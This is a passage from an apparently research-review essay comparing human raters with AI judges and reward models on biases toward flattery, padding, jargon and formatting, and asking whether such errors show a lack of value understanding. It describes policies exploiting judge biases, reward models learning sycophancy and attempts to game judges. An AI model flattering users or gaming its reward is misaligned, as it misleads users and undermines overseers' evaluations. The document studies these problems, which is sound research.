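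The main measure is a win–loss margin, which is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF the shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a margin of +10.6 percentage points, and the other comparisons were ties. The margin was +8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and +1.5 points for Community Alignment, a set of ratings collected in five countries to study differences in values. When ties are excluded, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. These figures don't show that agreement caused the choices, because the answers also differed in other ways.

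The margins change a good deal with the kind of claim the user made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since people favoured agreeable answers when users had their facts right. In HH-RLHF, the margin was much smaller when a user made an invalid moral claim. On Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement most when the user made a moral claim that the grader judged invalid, even more than when the user made a valid factual claim. The margin of −2.3% for Community Alignment is best read as no preference either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no error range for it and required only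 about 100 comparisons for each entry, so chance could produce a figure that small. Chance is much less likely to explain the +23.4% margin.

The three projects used different raters and gave them different tasks. On Chatbot Arena, a dubious moral claim in the user's message is often the voter's own. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the Community Alignment annotators may have been thinking more explicitly about values. These differences fit the experiments on interpersonal conflict, where people approved of answers that took their side.

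The comparison is not a clean test of that explanation, because the three sets also differ in topics, users and answers. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, since the margin for Community Alignment was still only +0.7% when the researchers kept just the English conversations. But results within that set vary too much to divide raters simply into a group that resists flattery and a group that falls for it. Annotators in the United States favoured agreeable answers to invalid factual claims, by a margin of +10.1%, but disfavoured them when users made contested claims about themselves (−14.2%).

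The margin in favour of the more agreeable answer also varied with what the user seemed to want. On Chatbot Arena, when the user made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the margin was −3.5%, slightly favouring the less agreeable answer. Margins tended to be larger when users were defensive or treated the matter as settled. More worryingly, the margin on Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8% when little was at stake to 16.3% when a great deal was, although in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%.

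The flags for inappropriate agreement give more direct evidence. In Chatbot Arena, only the chosen answer was flagged in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 8.8%. The corresponding figures were 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and the two were almost equal in Community Alignment. In most pairs, both answers had the fault or neither did, so it couldn't have decided the vote. When only one answer had it, people chose that answer about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 58% in HH-RLHF, which is a real but small error. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had also found significant but small differences in four sets of preference data, using a broader definition that includes protecting the user's self-image.

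Raters responded more strongly to unfair criticism. When only one of two answers on Chatbot Arena wrongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose the other about 74% of the time. They were right to do so, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if preference data is full of valid claims, a reward model trained on it can learn to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is valid. A reward model can therefore become sycophantic even if its raters did not favor sycophancy.

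Pressure towards agreement can also come from the instructions given to AI judges, rather than from human votes. In a further experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking instructions that emphasised 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained small models on scores from judges that followed these instructions, and others on scores from judges told to favour each value's opposite. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the value emphasised and 36.9% with its opposite, and it was higher with the value emphasised in all 20 cases. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some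 raised the rate and others lowered it. The result shows that a badly worded instruction can make an AI judge reward agreement, but not how often this happens in practice.

### A taste for flattery or a dislike of criticism

The experiments on interpersonal conflict compared an answer that took the user's side with one that disapproved. They did not include a neutral answer, partly because participants often read neutral replies as implicitly supportive. The higher ratings for the supportive answer could therefore mean that people like flattery or that they dislike being criticized.

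Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people each use one of four versions of the same model. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. Half the participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and the others got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. With only about 50 people using each version for each task, the study could have missed a small preference for extra flattery. The policy questions also had no settled answers, so rating the accuracy-first version low on them didn't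 mean preferring a falsehood.

Heavy flattery can backfire. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read AI replies to accounts of conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to gushing. Trust in the AI system and its perceived competence rose as the replies became more supportive, then fell as the praise became excessive.

People may also choose an agreeable system for reasons they would stand by. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful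 advice. Someone who picks a sympathetic listener in order to feel understood isn't making a mistake unless they also take the sympathy as evidence that they were right, as participants in the conflict experiments did.

Human raters therefore do reward flattery, but only in a limited way. They tend to favour answers that take their side and mark down answers that challenge them, sometimes when the challenge is deserved. A policy can exploit this error by learning to side with whoever is asking. Across large sets of ratings, however, the preference for undeserved agreement is weak, and in Community Alignment it almost disappears.

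## Are AI judges swayed by the same features, and as strongly?

How often a judge is swayed by padding depends partly on how good the padding is, so a rate for people from one experiment can't be compared with a rate for AI judges from another. In a few studies, people and AI judges compared the same answers, but the AI judges were mostly models from 2023 to 2025. Audits published in 2026 measured how large the biases are in newer judges, but only one also measured a bias in people, on a small scale.

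### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* makes the most direct comparison. It uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

To make a pair, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite its answer with more of the chosen feature. For length, they told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to take the feature out again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Rewriting can change a text in unintended ways, so they compared two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original answer, so that both texts would contain those changes.

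The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged 100 pairs for each of these four features. Three people voted on each pair and explained their choices, and the majority vote decided the result. The vagueness pairs came from questions about language research and needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers rated them. This weakens the vagueness result, because those raters knew the study's purpose.

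Seven AI judges evaluated the same pairs. Four were reward models trained on one collection of preference data, and three were prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured skew rate, which is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration rate, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. A judge can have the same skew rate as people and still disagree with them on every pair. This would happen if people and the judge each chose the flattering answer in half the pairs, but in opposite halves.

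Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about half for a judge choosing at random.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some features, however. The researchers report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie, as these raters could. The actual scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, against 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. Raters therefore agreed on length and sycophancy about as much as they would by chance. No judge could be expected to match the majority on each pair for these two features, so the overall rates are more informative.

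The human majority chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For answers with jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. People disliked both features. The reward models mildly favoured padding but were nearly indifferent to jargon, so their fault with jargon was failing to share people's dislike of it. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, which is no better than chance. The two groups favoured structure about equally, with the reward models choosing the list in 89.5% of pairs.

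The two kinds of AI judge responded differently to sycophancy. The prompted judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs. They therefore rewarded flattery about as often as people did, but often on different pairs.

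The crowdworkers had not written the opinionated questions, so the flattery was not aimed at them. The gap between people and prompted judges might be smaller if the raters were the users, as in the experiments on interpersonal conflict.

### What the training data recorded

The researchers also correlated each feature with the judges' choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly preferred answers with less of a feature, and +0.36 for a reward model, which preferred answers with more. Neither correlation is very strong, since even 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the choices.

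To find the source of the reward models' leanings, the researchers examined 2,500 training examples. When only one of the two answers was structured, that answer had been chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. They conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances like these into strong preferences.

The training data slightly favoured jargon, while people shown jargon on its own clearly disliked it. In ordinary answers, technical language may often come with real expertise, which voters have good reason to reward. The reward models were closer to the recorded votes than to the people in the experiment. One would expect this of a model that learns from choices without the reasons for them, as in the egg comparison.

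Training can remove some of this. When the researchers added training examples in which an answer with the unwanted feature lost, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though a change that small could be due to chance.

### Errors, opinions and admissions of ignorance

People did worse than AI judges in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 32 language models choose between answers in about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had already voted on them. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on 29 properties, such as friendliness and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. A regression estimated how likely an answer was to win if it was better on one property and equal on all the others. A result of 50% means the property makes no difference.

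People had a 62.86% chance of preferring the answer with fewer severe errors, and GPT-4-Turbo had a 76.19% chance. For moderate errors, the chances were 52.45% and 58.00%. Minor errors hardly affected either's preference.

GPT-4-Turbo had an unfair advantage because it had also marked the errors, so its votes would naturally agree with the marking. Four of the researchers checked the marking and agreed with 85.1% of the errors it had found, which suggests the marking was fairly good but doesn't remove the advantage. The other 31 models had no part in the marking, so their results are a better guide. The highest average any of them reached for severe errors was 65.27%, barely above the human figure. The evidence that people are less sensitive to errors than AI judges in general is therefore weak.

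The findings about opinions are harder to dismiss. When users had expressed a view, people valued support for that view more than any other property of an answer. When a question contained a mistake or a bias, people paid little attention to whether the answer corrected it, while GPT-4-Turbo valued the correction most. People also clearly disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, especially in conversation and in reply to unsafe requests. This preference is sometimes reasonable, because someone who asks a question usually wants an answer, but it rewards models for presenting guesses as knowledge.

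This is close to the reverse of the sycophancy result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where it was the AI judges that favoured agreement. The models and questions differed, but so did the raters' position, since arena voters usually write the questions themselves. Whether people or prompted judges are more easily flattered may depend largely on whether the people are judging answers to their own questions.

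Li and colleagues also tried to exploit the judges. They instructed four models to write answers with the three properties that a judge liked most, and compared these with GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the models' win rates rose by between 13 and 32 percentage points. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they changed by between −0.6 and +2.8 points. With human judges the gain was at most 3.75 points, although those judges were two of the researchers and saw only 80 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much easier to exploit than the human judges, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as hard to exploit as they were.

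In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) planted flaws in answers on purpose, so they didn't have to rely on a model to find them. They gave the same altered answers to human and AI judges. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both kinds of judge, to varying degrees. Since a fake reference adds nothing to an answer, humans and AI judges share a clear error here, not merely a taste.

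### Length with and without information

The findings on length seem to conflict. The crowdworkers disliked padded answers, but Li and colleagues found that length was one of the three properties people valued most in advice, conversation and answers to factual questions. Voters in public arenas also tend to favour longer answers.

Much of the conflict disappears once we consider what information the extra words add. If someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep, "About a week in the fridge, but no more than two hours at room temperature" is longer than "About a week" and more useful. Adding a paragraph on how cold slows bacteria would make the answer longer but not much more useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2024) makes this point more generally. It splits an answer's appeal into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and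 doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. A judge that favors informative answers will choose longer ones on average, even if length itself has no effect on its choices.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five prompted judges on padded and shortened answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was a version of the other padded with words that added no information, averaging 178 words against 64. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. Three of the judges favoured the padded answers, but all five chose the complete answer over the cut one in 88 to 100% of cases. This suggests that judges that favour padding can still recognise missing content, at least when more than half of the answer is gone.

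A preference for information also complicates the comparison with people. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned towards longer answers more than people did. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, found the opposite in six prompted judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and a second set of about 2,780 answers that people had rated against detailed criteria.

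Their method assumes that every answer, or pair of answers, has an underlying human score, and that an AI judge's score is a distorted copy of it:

AI score = β × human score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × bold text + …

A positive γ₁ means the judge gives length more credit than people do, a negative one means it gives less, and zero means it gives the same. For all six judges, γ₁ was negative on both sets, ranging from −0.54 to −2.05 for Chatbot Arena and from −0.39 to −0.83 for the other set. A judge with a negative γ₁ may still like long answers, but less than people do.

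The six AI judges gave more credit than arena voters did for bold text and less for creative and engaging answers. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that many arena visitors are there to play, and nobody had told these judges to value creativity. On technical questions alone, no difference between people and AI judges was statistically significant, though splitting the data left fewer questions, which made differences harder to detect.

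People therefore favoured length more than AI judges did in ordinary answers, but less when the length was padding. They may be better at telling useful words from empty ones. But the conditions also differed. The crowdworkers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had to justify each choice in writing, and the researchers warned that they would reject careless work, whereas Arena voters can click without reading to the end. Maia Polo and colleagues also analysed existing answers without altering them, so something that tends to accompany length could explain part of their result.

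### The size of the biases in 2026

In Soumik's test with padded answers, length bias varied widely between models. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score amounts to a margin of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance, so it isn't clear evidence of a preference for short answers. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss as chance.

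The instructions also affected the scores. When Soumik had the judges reason step by step before choosing, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The same model can therefore look unbiased or clearly biased depending on its prompt.

Soumik also compared human and AI preferences for formatting. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik and a volunteer chose between the versions in 30 pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

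This is weak evidence about people in general. Sixty verdicts leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the two annotators chose the same version in only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. One of them had also designed the study. The far larger group of crowdworkers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose structured answers about nine times in ten, as the reward models did. Together, the two studies don't clearly show that AI judges favour formatting more than people do. Some of the preference may also be sensible, because in Soumik's results it was generally strongest for maths, coding and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, where headings and bullet points help little.

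A much larger audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found almost no length bias. It tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions with expert ratings, and correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, including those for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models that had favoured padding most strongly in Soumik's test.

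These 21 correlations are surprisingly low. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, yet all of them are closer to zero than that. Longer answers are also often more complete, so even an unbiased judge would show some correlation. The measure may be missing something. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising because they used one set of instructions and one definition of length bias. They did not calculate the same correlation for the human experts, which would have shown whether the AI judges differed from people.

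The most recent audit, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge compared a better answer with a worse one, then compared them again after the researchers altered one answer or added a misleading note. To allow for inconsistency, the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same request twice.

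GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five 2026 judges penalized padding, rejecting the better answer too often when the researchers had padded it. Their instructions told them to ignore length, so in that sense they were still biased, but in the opposite direction. The penalty may be partly reasonable, because the better answers were meant to be clearer and padding makes a text less clear. The crowdworkers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also marked padding down, so newer judges may have moved closer to careful human readers on this feature.

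Other weaknesses have persisted in the newest judges, which were about as sensitive as the 2024 ones to an emotional tone, such as an angry explanation of a sum, and to invented citations. An invented citation tended to turn them against an answer. Lukassen and colleagues had no human ratings of these answers, and they point out that only human judgements could show whether some of the rewrites had made the answers worse.

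They also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each answer instead of writing text. At the median, a verdict from one of the 2026 language models cost 37 times as much as one from a typed model. The typed models were more biased. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers, and five were swayed by a note claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. None of the 2026 language models had either bias to the same degree. If developers choose the cheaper judges, the biases in actual use could be larger than those found in tests of the best language models.

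### People and AI judges, feature by feature

The table lists the comparisons in which people and AI judges saw the same answers. Percentages show how often a judge chose the answer with the feature, except in the last row.

| Feature | People | AI judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added to an answer | 33.7% | Reward models 60.1% | *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* |
| Length of ordinary answers | More credit than AI judges gave | Less credit than people gave, in all six judges | Maia Polo and colleagues |
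| Lists in place of prose | About the same as reward models | Reward models 89.5% | *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* |
| Markdown in place of prose | 57% (two people, 30 pairs) | 53% for GPT-4o, 73–97% for four others | Soumik |
| Jargon | 20.9% | Reward models 47.5% | *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* |
| Agreement with a stranger's opinion | About 50% | Prompted judges about 75–85%, reward models slightly below people | *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* |
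| Fewer severe errors (chance of winning) | 62.86% | GPT-4-Turbo 76.19%, the other models at most 65.27% | Li and colleagues |

Confident wording, one of the three features in the original complaint, is missing here because none of these studies changed it alone and showed the results to both people and AI judges. Hosking and colleagues showed that human raters notice fewer errors when the tone is assertive. The closest evidence on AI judges concerns emotional tone and invented citations rather than confidence, so we can't yet tell from these comparisons whether AI judges are better or worse than people on this feature.

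People and AI judges behaved most alike on structured answers, where people and reward models had much the same preference, and on fake references, which misled both. Reward models also favoured flattery about as often as people did, though not in the same answers. The AI judges of 2025 were swayed more than people by padding and jargon, and the prompted ones were much more likely than people to side with a stranger's opinion. People did worse than AI judges when the opinion was probably their own, and they gave less weight than GPT-4-Turbo to correcting a user's mistake. People may also be worse at noticing severe errors, but this is uncertain because GPT-4-Turbo had two roles.

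These differences make it hard to defend claim (1), that a judge with exploitable errors does not understand human values, by counting only large errors. Neither human raters nor AI judges consistently make the larger errors. The size of an AI judge's length bias also depends on its instructions, so the narrower claim would imply that GPT-4o stopped understanding human values when Soumik asked it to reason step by step.

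## Does a predictable error show that a judge lacks understanding?

Claim (1), that exploitable errors rule out an understanding of human values, depends on what errors show about whoever makes them. Linguists and psychologists have faced this problem for decades, because speakers, infants and animals often know more than their behaviour suggests.

### Knowledge and its use

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with everyday slips. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of memory, even if they know every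 construction in it. But someone who speaks only English and can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

Researchers can test whether a failure reflects missing knowledge by removing another possible cause and testing again. Babies may drop their toys because they don't expect them to fall, or just because their hands are clumsy. To test babies without relying on hand control, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, which suggests they already knew something about gravity.

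The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but this may be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This result strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack human language.

Firestone wants researchers to treat machines in the same way. They can give machines human limitations, give people a machine's limitations, or adapt the task to suit each. For example, some image classifiers label a picture of meaningless noise as a crossword puzzle. These classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone gave participants a similarly restricted choice, the participants picked the machine's label more often than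 they would have by chance.

Another difference between people and machines remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine image classifiers performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best classifier was still not clearly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, people and machines chose between the same two labels, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these classifiers, which are much older and simpler than today's AI judges, probably lacked the ability to make this judgment.

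Scores from human raters also measure performance. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how well people solve a set of abstract puzzles, warns that its averages depend on pay, time pressure and who takes part, and do not measure what people are able to do. The same is true of the scores in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the raters were teachers and editors working in a hurry, and hardly anyone would conclude from their mistakes that they can't read.

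### Excuses for people and for machines

A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a nervous student can fail despite knowing it. Psychologists take both possibilities seriously in people. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers often suspect a language model of succeeding without the ability being tested, but seldom ask whether a model that failed has that ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a similar habit among linguists who use Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models as mere records of how people talk.

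To avoid assuming that a model has a mind, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it:

- **The test demands something extra.** Researchers can ask a model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to answer a question about grammar.
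- **The model has too little computation.** A model that fails when it must answer immediately may succeed if it first writes out its reasoning.
- **Another process interferes.** One small network learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to spoil its results until later in training.

Test conditions can also differ between people and models. In one study, people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that researchers can read human qualities into a model too easily, or make the opposite mistake of dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human or because the model falls short of a standard that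 people wouldn't meet either.

These obstacles could affect AI judges too. A reward model, for instance, usually has to give its whole assessment as one number, with no chance to reason or explain. But an obstacle that could explain an error may not be its actual cause. If GPT-4o favoured padded answers because it had too little computation, reasoning step by step should have reduced its length bias, but in Soumik's test it made the bias worse.

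In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) discusses "anthropofabulation", his word for defining an ability by how people do it while exaggerating how well they do it. Researchers have made this mistake with animals, for example by testing children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. The same mistake with AI judges would be to compare them with an imagined human reader who checks every claim, ignores tone and can say exactly why one answer is better.

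People often can't explain their own choices accurately. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers ask people to choose an option, distract them, and then hand them a different one. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. This matters for the parity test because value understanding, as defined here, includes being able to explain why. An AI judge has a real fault if its stated reasons did not produce its verdict, but people have the same fault.

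Buckner also describes players of the video game *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. Nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game. The players are a good comparison for a policy that exploits its reward, but a weaker one for a judge, which is the one being exploited. Buckner's example of artificial sweeteners is closer to the judge's case. Sweetness was a fairly reliable sign of calories until sweeteners provided sweetness without the calories, much as length is often a sign of information until someone adds padding. A person who enjoys diet cola can still understand nutrition.

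Buckner's argument removes a reason to deny that machines have an ability, but it doesn't show that they have it, and he says he didn't intend it to.

### When a failure counts against an ability

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the reasoning behind claims like (1) and ask when it works. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but is at chance on everyone else's. The tutor begins to suspect that the student has memorised the answers. The general argument has three steps:

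- (a) A model with some ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
- (b) The model fails at one of these tasks.
- (c) We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Grzankowski and his co-authors accept that this argument can work, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. For example, language models have struggled to count the letter r in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the failure reflects the form of their input more than their ability to reason.

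People also make predictable mistakes that nobody takes as proof of a missing ability. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question may trigger a familiar answer too quickly.

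The argument often fails at step (a) when people apply it to AI judges. A judge that chooses the three-week answer may understand that the user wants to avoid food poisoning and be wrong only about how long eggs keep. Most of the errors that raters missed in the reading and programming experiments were of this kind. They show that the raters couldn't check the answers, and have little to do with values.

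Preferring padding or flattery is closer to a failure of value understanding, because a judge that understands what users want well should know that they gain nothing from an empty paragraph. But there are other explanations, and the judge may, for example, be using length as a shortcut because long answers are usually more informative. The pattern of errors can help tell these apart. If a judge prefers a longer answer even when the extra text is gibberish, it probably has little grasp of either answer. A shortcut is more likely if it prefers the longer answer only when the two are otherwise hard to separate.

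Grzankowski and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no agreed line between the errors that rule out an ability and those that don't, although a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against it. Their condition is also hard to apply when one explanation is only somewhat better than another. Probabilities make such cases easier to handle.

### How much a bias should change someone's mind

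How strongly a bias suggests that a judge doesn't understand human values depends on how common the bias is among judges that do understand them and among judges that don't. If it is about equally common in both groups, finding it in a particular judge is almost no evidence that the judge lacks understanding.

As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a judge understands values. Out of 200 such judges, they would expect 100 to understand and 100 not to. If 80% of the judges that understand and 90% of the others show length bias, 170 judges are biased, and 80 of those understand. On learning that a judge is biased, this person should lower their estimate of the chance that it understands from 50% to 80/170, or 47%. If the bias rates are instead 10% and 60%, only 10 of the 70 biased judges understand, and the estimate should fall to 14%.

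Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With U for "the judge understands" and B for "the judge shows the bias":

P(U | B) = P(B | U) × P(U) / [P(B | U) × P(U) + P(B | not U) × P(not U)]

The same method shows what to conclude from finding no bias:

| Share with the bias among judges that understand | Share with the bias among the others | Belief after finding the bias | Belief after finding no bias |
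|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.69 |

When nearly every judge has the bias, not finding it is stronger evidence than finding it. In the top row, finding the bias barely changes the belief, while not finding it raises the belief to 0.67.

Several biases make a stronger case than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent. If a judge showed three independent biases, each with the 80% and 90% figures, the belief would fall to 0.41. With the 10% and 60% figures, it would fall below 0.01. If an AI judge learned to favour length, confidence and flattery from the same set of human votes, finding the second and third biases adds much less evidence than it would if they were independent.

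Nobody has measured the real figures, because that would require first sorting judges by whether they understand. The closest evidence comes from people, who nearly everyone agrees do understand human values. Between 71% and 90% of the raters in Wen's experiments, depending on the condition, made more mistakes after the model had learned to persuade them. So for people judging under pressure, about 80% is far more realistic than 10%.

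The human evidence bears most directly on claim (1) here. Someone who treats an AI judge's bias as strong evidence that it lacks understanding is assuming that judges that understand would rarely have that bias, and people are a large group of counterexamples. The assumption could still be true of AI judges. They don't get tired or bored, so one that understood values might avoid mistakes that people make at the end of a long shift. But that claim is specific to machines and needs its own evidence.

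### Biases copied from human choices

A reward model is likely to show the bias whether or not it understands values, because training fits its scores to the raters' choices, including the biased ones. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, roughly as LMSYS's analysis implies, then the reward model that best fits these choices under the logistic function scores the longer answer 0.24 points higher.

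A reward model that understood human values perfectly would still learn the raters' bias toward length, because ignoring length would make it predict their votes less accurately, and training would correct that. The bias is therefore about equally likely whether or not the model understands those values. If 95% of reward models in both groups had the bias, finding it in a model would leave a 0.5 probability that the model understands unchanged.

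A judge that copies its raters can be expected to show only as much bias as they had. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models chose padded answers far more often than people did when judging the same pairs. The models had learned from other people's votes on ordinary answers, where a longer answer often is better. They may have learned to reward length without learning when it is useful. That would be some evidence that they failed to distinguish useful length from padding, but not that they understood nothing about values.

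Copying human raters is also a weaker excuse for prompted judges. Developers usually train general language models partly on human preferences, so these models may have learned some of the same biases. But a prompted judge has instructions in plain words. If they tell it to ignore length and it still favours longer answers, it has failed at its task, even if its training explains why.

Sceptics also use training to explain away a model's successes, for example by saying that it only looks thoughtful because it learned to imitate thoughtful text. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the training explanation competes with the explanation that the model has the ability, and is better. Often the two are compatible. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small reasoning task, so training on prediction could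 teach a model to reason. But they accept that when a model describes its conscious experiences, its training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains what it says completely.

A reward model's verdicts seem to lie somewhere in between. People's values partly determine how they vote, so a model that learns to predict votes may learn something about those values. It may instead predict votes from surface features alone, such as length and formatting. We can't tell which happened just from knowing how it was trained.

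Agreement with human raters is also weak evidence of whether a judge understands. If raters prefer padded answers, a judge can match them by preferring padding too. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means being right as often as people are, from human-like performance, which includes making the same mistakes and having the same doubts. They point out that copying people's errors may be counterproductive when a question has a right answer.

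In their experiment, 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as morality, irony and social situations. On average, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" had the official label "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness. A model could therefore score highly on this benchmark while disagreeing with most people, or the reverse. Neither its score nor its agreement with people would be enough to show whether it understood support.

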